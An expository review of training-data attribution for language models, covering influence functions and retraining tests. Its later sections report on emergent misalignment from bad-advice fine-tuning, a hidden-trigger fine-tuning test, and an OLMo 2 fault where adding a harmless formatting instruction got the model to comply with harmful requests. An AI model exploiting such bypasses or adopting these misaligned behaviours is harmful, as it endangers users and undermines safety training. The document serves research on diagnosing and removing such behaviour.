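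They measure an example's influence by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the whole distribution moves. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution moved the mean only modestly but made the models disagree much more. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. On handwritten digits, they also found examples whose removal reduced the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed this. These models are tiny, and no one has shown that the same calculation is accurate for a large language model.

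Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that the slope through training approaches the classical influence function as training continues, except for a component in the flat directions of the loss. The proof assumes that the learning rate decays suitably and that the parameters settle at a local minimum. In a small regression network, the two sets of predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The theorem is less useful for language models that stop training well before their parameters settle.

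### Detecting the effect of a single example

Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that the poor match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining may be due to noise in the test. For example, if removing an example changes the output by 0.01 on average, and the output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring the change with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 800 independent runs with the example and 800 without it.

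Li and colleagues reduced this noise by pairing runs. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 passages and chose 50 of them at random to remove one at a time. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one passage missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting values and data order. They then averaged the effect of each removal over the seeds.

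Across 487 test passages, the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of the 50 removals was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. These methods can therefore detect the average effects of single examples, but they get much of the order wrong. Some noise surely remains in the measured effects after 50 seeds, and without an estimate of it we can't tell how close a perfect method would come to 1. The published 95% intervals, 0.38 to 0.41 for LoRIF and 0.35 to 0.38 for LoGRA, account only for the choice of test passages. All passages share the same 50 removals, so a different 50 might move both correlations outside these intervals.

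Removing ranked groups of passages gave a clearer result. Li and colleagues started with the full set of 232,585 training passages and, for each of ten test passages, removed the top-ranked or bottom-ranked 1%. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a passage better. With LoRIF's ranking, removing the top 1% raised perplexity by 2.9 on average, and removing the bottom 1% lowered it by 0.7. Both removals took out the same number of passages, so the difference must come from which passages were removed.

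### Forecasting while a model learns arithmetic

Language models learn most of what they know in long runs from random starting values, which are harder to study than fine-tuning. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on two small language models trained in this way. Half of the training text came from the web, and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats:

- worked examples, which state a problem and then each step
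- isolated facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176
- procedures in words
- traces of computer code.

None of the training problems required adding first and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems of that kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The larger model, with 152 million parameters, eventually solved all 200.

MAGIC failed over a full run of the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters. The slope grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each of 30,518 backward steps, enough to multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰. The largest ordinary 32-bit floating-point number is about 10³⁸, and about 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the slope at each step made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds.

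Each of those figures comes from 12 removals, too few to tell 0.2 from 0 or from 0.5, although a true value near 0.9 is very unlikely. The capped scores are also no longer exact slopes, so the experiment does not show how well exact slopes would have predicted the effects. But if the effect of a tiny early change can grow that much, even a single removal is probably too large a change for a straight line to predict its effect.

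Predictions were much more accurate over short training windows. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for 100 more steps on new data, and scored only the data in those steps. For each window, they retrained from the same checkpoint 48 times, each time with 1% of the window's data removed. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the one that began when the model could solve 17 of the 200 problems. They also tested simple gradient dot products in two of the larger model's windows, where the scores were 0.21 and 0.13.

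These forecasts concern the loss at the end of the window, not the behaviour of the finished model. They became less accurate as windows grew longer. With batches of 256 blocks of text on the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. The longest window that gives accurate forecasts probably depends on the batch size too. In the tests with a fixed amount of data, smaller batches meant more steps, so those results cannot separate the effect of batch size from that of window length.

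Even an accurate ranking of blocks applied only to its own run. Rankings from different random seeds had correlations between 0.00 and 0.08. Changing only the batch size, the optimizer or the constant under Adam's square root gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 on identical blocks. The top-scoring 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with the top 5% in another about as much as expected by chance. One run is therefore not enough to conclude that a certain block of text teaches arithmetic in general.

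The four formats gave more stable results. Worked examples and isolated facts appeared two to three times as often as expected among the most helpful 5% of blocks in the first two windows, and about equally often among the most harmful 5%. This pattern held across runs. The positive and negative scores largely cancelled, so each format's average score was close to zero and changed sign between windows.

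To measure how much each format mattered overall, Lee and colleagues deleted one format at a time. Each deletion removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks. They then started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, with three random seeds for each deletion.

| Deleted data | Problems solved out of 200 (average of three seeds) |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
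| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Web text | 163 |
| Random blocks | 148 |

The four arithmetic formats rank in the same order by the effect of deleting them as by their share of the most helpful blocks, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. But the effects differed much more than the shares did. Worked examples were only slightly more common than isolated facts among the helpful blocks, yet deleting them reduced the number of problems solved by 148, compared with 22 for the facts. Deleting web text may have helped only because it raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

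The zero for worked examples is hard to interpret, because the test problems use the same layout as those examples. The trained models depend heavily on layout. On other simple arithmetic problems, they scored up to 99% in familiar formats and at most 2% when the same problems were in ordinary English. Without worked examples, the model solved fewer problems than the 17 it could already solve, which suggests that it lost the layout at least as much as the arithmetic. The drop of 22 problems for isolated facts is better evidence about arithmetic itself, since those facts share neither the layout nor the chained steps of the test.

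## Do high-scoring training examples contain what the model learned?

Support and contribution can differ for training documents, as they can for passages in a prompt. A document supports an answer if a reader could work out the answer from it, and it contributed to the answer if training on it made the answer more probable. A biography that gives Marie Curie's birthplace supports the answer "Warsaw" even if the model never trained on it. People who trace an answer to the training data usually read the top-ranked documents and expect to find the answer there, which confuses contribution with support.

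Influence scores are meant to measure how much a training example contributed to an output, and the first results from large models hinted that this can differ from how well the example supports the output. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passages were more abstractly related to the output in larger models than in smaller ones, and that influence fell almost to zero when a passage's key phrases came in the opposite order. For example, if a prompt names a country and the response names its capital, a sentence that gives the capital first would have hardly any influence, even though it supports the answer just as well.

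### Influence against keyword search

Chang and colleagues compared their method TrackStar with two others, BM25 and Gecko. BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model. Gecko compares the meaning of texts through embeddings. For each factual question from the earlier tests of TrackStar, all three methods searched the whole training corpus, and a separate language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. The score was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first supporting document. A method that always ranked the first supporting document second would score 0.5.

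| Method | MRR | Questions with a supporting document in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step on a top-ten document |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search with BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but much worse at finding documents that raise the answer's probability when the model trains on them. In a second test, on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, a training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised that probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices, so poor searching by BM25 does not explain the difference.

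However, the last column favours TrackStar, because TrackStar picks documents by their gradients in the finished model, and one more training step follows those same gradients. If the model learned a fact from a document early in training, another step on that document may change the finished model little, so the document would score poorly on this measure even if it had contributed a great deal. Chang and colleagues suggest that such saturation partly explains why, for the most common facts, fewer of TrackStar's top ten documents state the fact.

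For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40% of TrackStar's top-ten documents stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the two names in it. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top document was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. A model that knows nothing about Shumye could still guess an Ethiopian city from the first name, so a page about another Alemayehu may well have contributed. Other top documents look like noise. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top document was about a gaming podcast.

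TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training, which suggests that better models learn facts more from documents that state them.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether the pattern differs between recalling a fact and reasoning through a problem. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 7-billion- and 35-billion-parameter Cohere models. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions.

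For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the maths questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Ruis and colleagues found documents containing steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents ranked outside the top 500, so the low maths figures were not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

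The documents that ranked highly for maths questions often showed a method for solving them. The top 100 documents included a formula or code for the slope of a line between two points for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document's influence on one slope question also tended to predict its influence on another with different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

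The 20 slope questions differ only in their numbers, so they are far from 20 independent tests. With the larger model, the same eight documents account for all 51 appearances of a slope procedure. The 5 million documents are also a small sample of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the rest could include rare documents with worked answers, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. In their retraining check, which used fine-tuning data, removing the highest-scoring documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Nobody retrained the models without the slope documents, so it's unknown how much the models' answers depended on them.

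### Removing a property and looking for it

Both of those studies lacked an independent record of which documents had taught the model. In November 2026 Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that supplies one, at least approximately:

1. Find every training sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both France and Paris.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences.
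3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score about 5 million training sentences for each of those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

Each test question pairs a correct sentence s⁺ with an incorrect one s⁻, and the score of training sentence z is the difference between its influence on the two:

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻).

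Subtracting a training example's influence on "The boy hurt herself" from its influence on "The boy hurt himself" cancels most of what the sentences share and leaves its influence on the choice between "himself" and "herself".

The models are small, use the GPT-2 design and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. The facts come from a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two named things. Sindlinger and colleagues tested only facts whose two names occur together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 for a mixed corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. A fact counted as known only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different phrasings. The last column below gives the best result of three methods, which was K-FAC for grammar and TrackStar for facts.

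| Property | Example | Accuracy before and after filtering | Questions kept | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% → 91.3% | 69 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% → 54.0% | 33 | 51% |
| Wh-islands | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% → 44.5% | 191 | 50% |
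| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% → 49.9% | 354 | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Paris is the capital of France | 18.8% → 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same | 20.5% → 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

Even the lowest of these figures is far above chance. If 100 of the 5 million sentences mention both names, a randomly chosen sentence has a 0.002% chance of being one of them. But someone who reads the top ten sentences for a Wikipedia fact will find, on average, seven or eight that don't mention both names.

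BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision, but this was nearly automatic. Sindlinger and colleagues identified the reflexive sentences by searching for reflexive pronouns, and the two test sentences differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting their BM25 scores leaves a search for "himself". Many of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly were relevant even without a reflexive. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. The figure for wh-islands is imprecise because the filter used to identify them had only 62% precision and 62% recall in a hand-checked sample.

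The subtraction also needs a known wrong alternative, which someone investigating an ordinary answer may not have. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there", wh-islands and facts, but clearly worse results for reflexives and polarity items.

### Why facts are hard to recover

Filtering lowered factual accuracy by only 3.7 points on the mixed corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, 261 facts went from right to wrong, but 158 went from wrong to right, which partly offset the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced competition between answers. For instance, a model that has seen less about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

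Chance is another possible cause. The team trained each model once, and the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders, so some answers would have flipped in both directions even without filtering. If chance produced most of the 158 gains, it probably produced a similar number of the 261 losses, and the removed sentences would then explain only about 100 of the facts in the test. Some of the low precision would come from questions whose answers changed by chance, where there was nothing to recover. Chance is less of a concern for grammar. For quantifiers after "there", 69 answers went from right to wrong and only one went from wrong to right.

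Among the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for each Wikipedia fact, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on dividing by gradient length, which gives a single name a large weight in a very short text.

Sentences with only one of the two names could still contribute by teaching the model which names are likely answers in general, though they are all counted as misses in the precision figure. We can't tell from this experiment whether they do contribute, because the filter removed sentences with both names as well as sentences with just one fairly rare name. Any loss of accuracy could come from removing either kind.

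### Retraining without the indirect evidence

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026) reports the missing retraining test for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each, the researchers set aside the sentences that contain the construction, took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) from the remainder, and trained a new model without them. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. They repeated this with five sets of starting values.

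Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for every phenomenon and every set of starting values. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the phenomenon in question but only 0.3 points on the others.

A training sentence can therefore help a model learn a construction that the sentence doesn't contain. One test pair tests whether the model matches "a lot of patients who can sell some couch" with "themselves" rather than "itself". An influential training sentence for this phenomenon was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive and its subject but lacks the clause between them. Where the researchers could measure partial matches like this one, the matches were a median of 4.7 times as common in the high-scoring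 group as in the control. Sentences with the full construction made up at most 34% of the overall top 60,000 for any phenomenon, and the median was under 6%.

For the five most common constructions, removing the indirect sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contain the construction. The comparison is uneven because the indirect sentences were chosen by influence score and the others at random. The largest losses tended to be on phenomena that the models had barely learned, and the questions used for scoring and testing came from the same templates, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect the templates more than the grammar. The experiment also tests the indirect sentences only as a group, so it doesn't show whether they are ranked correctly.

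### One fact in fifty documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, test the attribution of facts more cleanly than Wikipedia allows by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. The model could have learned a function's value only from the documents that describe it. If N documents describe a function, a method's score is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top N.

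When one document stated each fact, this share was about 0.9 for TRAK and 0.70 for EK-FAC. With 50 documents per fact, it fell to below 0.1 for TRAK and to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero at every N. BM25 did well throughout because each function has a unique name to search for.

The scores could be accurate despite these results. With 50 redundant documents, even exact leave-one-out scores could be close to zero. A document in the same format as the question might also contribute by teaching the model how to complete such sentences.

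But Yu and colleagues also found a fault that they could repair. Most methods use the gradient of the ordinary training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the next token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)), and the two gradients are related by

∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−ln(p/(1 − p))).

When the trained model gives a token a probability p of 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. The token that states a well-learned fact often has a probability this high, while the unpredictable words around it have larger gradients and dominate the document's score. Yu and colleagues used log-odds gradients instead and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For simple gradient dot products, with 50 documents per fact and the irrelevant documents included, the two changes together raised the share recovered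 from 0.01 to 1.00. The ten-token rule alone raised it to 0.30, and log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35.

They then retrained models on a benchmark of real facts that Park and colleagues had used to test TRAK. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, accuracy fell by 8% with its original scores and by 40% with log-odds gradients. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. So the original scores had missed documents that did contribute. This also fits with saturation, since log-odds gradients restore weight to text that the model has already learned.

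### Training on the output instead

Another method runs the calculation in reverse. To a first approximation, if a training step on text A lowers the loss on text B, an equal step on B lowers the loss on A by the same amount. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, therefore train on the model's output. They make one copy of the model that takes ten steps towards the output and another that takes ten steps away from it, and score each training passage x by

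|loss on x after the steps towards − loss on x after the steps away|.

This avoids computing a gradient for every training passage, but each new output requires two passes through the whole corpus.

One test trained small models for one step on the top-ranked passages and measured the relative change in the output's probability. For a model trained on Wikipedia, using ten passages changed the probability by 78% with the new method, 57% with BM25, and 9% with both TrackStar and random selection. Using only the top passage changed it by 159% with BM25 and 134% with the new method.

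BM25 beat TrackStar here, although it lost the same kind of test in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. The outputs may explain much of this, because shared wording is a good guide to contribution when a small model nearly repeats its training text. Asked about ancient Rome, for example, the model wrote that the civilisation was "centered on the city of Rome", and a training passage contained those exact words. Berdoz and colleagues also left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to the questions. Their score and their test both ignore the sign of the change, so a passage that makes the output less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. They confirmed the ranking by full retraining, but for only four outputs.

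### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that searches a corpus of trillions of tokens for the longest stretches of a model's output that appear there word for word. The system does not estimate whether the matching documents contributed to the output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains that the search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. BM25 then ranks the documents that contain a match.

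A match proves that the words are in the training data, but not that the model needed that document to write them, because a common phrase may occur in thousands of others. The search also misses documents that taught the same thing in different words. In code, renaming a variable is enough to break a long match into short ones that many files share. In that study's tests on passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 30 to 45 points below that of a rival method.

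*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a 32-billion-parameter model's judgements of moral dilemmas. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is usually a few words long, so its share would be small in any case. Training documents that share none of the decision's wording could still have shaped it.

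A list of supporting documents can thus differ from a list of contributing documents even when both are correct. A reader who wants to check a claim needs documents that state it, and keyword search is better at finding those. A developer who wants to remove a fact from a model needs to know which documents contributed to it, because deleting the supporting ones may not be enough. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on the full Wikipedia, and it answered correctly on 659 of the tested facts. When they removed every sentence in which their search found both names from a fact and retrained the model, it still got 398 of the 659 right. The search may have missed some supporting sentences, and a few of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses from the list of possible answers.

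## Can attribution find the training data behind unwanted behaviour?

Deleting the sentences that state a fact often leaves the model still knowing it. A developer who tries to remove an unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice, could run into the same problem. Most research on this concerns fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, because the datasets are small enough to train on many times over. The usual test has four steps:

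1. Score every fine-tuning example for its contribution to the behaviour.
2. Remove the highest-scoring examples, or change them.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on the new data.
4. Compare the behaviour with that of a model trained without the same number of random examples.

The random removal matters because losing any data shortens training, which can weaken a behaviour by itself. If removing the 10% of examples with the highest attribution scores lowers the rate of a behaviour from 40% to 30%, but removing a random 10% lowers it to 31%, choosing examples by score worked barely better than choosing them at random.

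### Bad career advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues asked whether all the harmful examples contribute equally to this effect. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a judge model rate the answers.

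No single answer can represent this behaviour, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the output measure

Σₖ (sₖ − s̄) × log p(answer k),

where sₖ is the judge's rating of answer k and s̄ is the average rating for that question. Subtracting the average cancels whatever good and bad answers share, such as being in English. They estimated each training example's influence on this measure with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times for each condition.

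| Examples removed | Answers judged misaligned |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information, but removing the top fifth leaves most of the misbehaviour in place. A random 5% of the examples is enough to produce roughly the full rate, so the examples are largely redundant. The result in the last row is more surprising because those examples are harmful too, but they probably dilute the stronger ones. A model trained only on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, in just under 80% of cases instead of about 95%. The scores may therefore partly measure how strongly an example teaches bad career advice, with the broader misbehaviour following from that.

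Paulo and colleagues also tested ten other models. For all ten, removing the most influential examples from the training data left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential ones. But the most influential examples differed between models. For bad advice about cars, most correlations between models' influence scores were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Another model's scores still helped in choosing what to remove from OLMo's data, though less than OLMo's own scores did.

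It isn't clear what makes an example influential. Confident and plainly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by ratings of such properties changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

### From a single answer to a concept

An output measure based on a single answer can pick up that answer's incidental wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that was asked about revenge. The model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

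Their alternative replaces the answer's log-probability with a concept direction. This is a list of numbers v, chosen so that a model's activations point further along v when a text shows some trait, such as being evil. The output measure is

f(x) = v · a(x),

where a(x) is the activation at one layer for the text x. The rest of the influence calculation stays the same, with the gradient of f in place of the gradient of the log-probability. For the revenge answer, this version picked out training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

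Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half harmful. On all four, removing the top-ranked examples and retraining lowered the "evil" rating more with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. On the insecure code, training on everything gave a rating near 1 out of 100, while training only on the most influential examples gave one about ten times as high. Unlike ordinary influence functions, however, Concept Influence estimates an example's effect on activations along v. An example could shift those activations without changing what the model writes, so the evidence connecting these scores to behaviour comes from the retraining.

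They also derived cheaper versions. Ignoring curvature, and ignoring how the parameters connect one text's activations to another's, reduces the score to v · ∇ₐL, the part of the training example's gradient that lies along v. A further approximation gives

v · [a(training response) − a(the model's own response)],

which needs no gradients. The cheapest version drops the second term and keeps only v · a(training response). It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for the full method, but it gives high scores to text that the model would have written anyway. It sometimes failed completely on a set of school maths problems with wrong solutions, plausibly because an arithmetic mistake doesn't look evil on the page.

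### A fault in real training data

Researchers deliberately planted the harmful examples in these experiments, but *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. The model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It learned this behaviour in preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one.

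They represented each of the 378,341 pairs by the difference in activations between its two responses, and the behaviour by the difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts. They ranked the pairs by how closely each pair's direction matched the behaviour's. Then they removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to 120 test prompts, which was 7.6% before any change.

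| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Activation direction | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| A model's ratings of toxicity | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Xiao and Aranguri report that removal reduced the rate by 63% and switching by 78%. But switching random pairs also lowered the rate, from 7.6% to 5.0%, so nearly half of the drop from switching did not depend on which pairs they chose. The three random removals differ by up to 1.5 points, which roughly indicates how much results vary between training runs. Compared with that variation, the gap between attribution and chance is large, but most of the gaps between attribution methods are not.

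Attribution worked here because the data contained a specific error. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Twenty language models had written the responses, some of them far more than their share of the harmful ones. A variant of the method identified the four most over-represented models, and removing all their responses cut the rate to 1.2%.

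### When the expected examples rank low

Influence scores can also miss training examples that seem to be the obvious cause of a behaviour. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, after which it obeyed about 90% of harmful requests instead of 0.2%. They then checked whether each method's top-ranked training example for a harmful prompt was one of the 20. Three gradient-based methods succeeded at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for picking at random and 97.7% for comparing the model's internal activations. The gradient-based methods did well when half of the examples were harmful or when the data contained only one hidden trigger phrase, but badly when it contained several.

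Li and colleagues propose three reasons:

- **Approximation error.** They argue that the Hessian of a large model has curvature in few directions, so that the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ. In that case, influence functions reduce to gradient similarity.
- **Uncertain convergence.** The theory assumes a model at a minimum, and the scores were unstable during fine-tuning.
- **Parameters are not behaviour.** Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far (0.13 from the original model), but only the harmful data changed the model's safety.

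The work on stopped training and flat directions described earlier supports the second reason well. The first reason holds only when damping is large compared with curvature. Having few curved directions is not enough, because the training gradients lie in those directions. The third reason is weaker still, because an influence score measures only the part of the parameters' movement that affects the output.

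The main test also relies on the assumption that the harmful examples should rank highest individually. They caused the change as a group, but if any ten of the 20 would have been enough, removing one would have almost no effect. Comparing activations finds examples that resemble the output, and methods that do this score well on the test. Paulo and colleagues have evidence that finding harmful examples is a different task from finding the examples that most affect the model's behaviour. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a classifier called WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC chose changed misalignment at least as much as removing those WildGuard chose.

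Li and colleagues also retrained models on only the examples each method selected. On sentiment and grammar tasks, the examples chosen by activation similarity produced better models than those chosen by influence. There was little difference on arithmetic.

### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

In July 2026 Rosser and Lee posted a more troubling result, *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, 1% of its usual fine-tuning set, and studied seven behaviours:

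- using bold text
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests.

They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, two activation-based methods and a language model that read each example. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

Removing the top-ranked training examples had a clear effect only on refusal. For the other behaviours, it generally worked no better than removing random examples, and often worse. One apparent success, on ethical frameworks, came from a training run that had failed to produce a working assistant. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Stripping the bold markers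 from the training data did not lower the share of answers with bold text.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through small contributions from nearly all the data, or the model may already have learned them in an earlier stage of training, which included conversations and written reasoning, so that fine-tuning only brings out an assistant character the model already has. They favour the second explanation. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out every behaviour except refusal, though bold text and comments about feelings were less common. When the researchers started the original model's reasoning with "Okay," and counted only usable answers, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. When they repeated part of the experiment on a version of the model from before that earlier stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for comments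 about feelings.

One reader of the post combined the two explanations, suggesting that fine-tuning strengthens a character that happens to like bold text or hold liberal views, and that the cues that evoke it are spread through the text in ways people cannot recognise. Another reader tried a quick replication using Claude and got a different result for bold text. Removing the markers helped when it covered the right documents and not only the coding ones. The replication's starting model also used bold text in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original study, perhaps because the questions differed. The bold-text result therefore deserves less weight than the rest.

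The experiment shows that these rankings do not help a developer remove the behaviours, but it doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. If every example contributes equally to a behaviour, removing any 10% has the same effect, so even a perfect ranking can't beat chance. The same is true if any small part of the data is enough to bring out the behaviour.

The small scale is another limit. The fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant-style answer about half the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3, so its training may have been too short to teach behaviours that longer training would.

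### Why mixed datasets are easier

Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on a simpler problem, a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed half of the data.

| Examples removed by | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Chance | 50% | 13.9% |
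| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 68% | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0% |

Here a language model can find the cause by reading the data, because half of it is bad advice and the other half is ordinary conversation. Removing the bad half is certain to work, because the ordinary conversations do not produce the behaviour and the original model does not have it. A developer investigating bold text or political leanings has none of these advantages. A realistic cause might also make up a fraction of one per cent of the data, rather than half.

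EK-FAC did poorly even on this mixture, although it worked for Paulo and colleagues, perhaps partly because their output measure contrasts good answers with bad ones. The activation method removed slightly less of the financial advice than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. Unless that difference is noise between training runs, it again suggests that some bad examples matter more than others.

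Attribution is not always harder on a realistic dataset. Xiao and Aranguri succeeded on the full preference data of a published model. Their case resembles the artificial mixtures in probably the most important way, because a limited set of examples directly rewarded the unwanted behaviour. Refusal may be similar, since the model began to refuse again when Rosser and Lee added their top-ranked refusal examples to the coding problems.

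### Deleting, repeating or rewriting

When removing high-scoring training examples fails to correct an unwanted behaviour, the scores may have picked the wrong examples, or removal may have been the wrong way to change them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations by selecting one set of examples and changing it in several ways. They studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in OLMo 2 1B, Qwen3.5 2B, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 7B.

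They used EK-FAC to score each fine-tuning example's influence on the log-probability of suitable abstentions on 300 questions. For each model they took the 2.5% of examples with the most positive scores, which they call "supposedly helpful", and the 2.5% with the most negative, "supposedly harmful". In one helpful example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is that a fictional character's number is not available. In a harmful one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar, "or not something you know?", and the response is a confident comparison.

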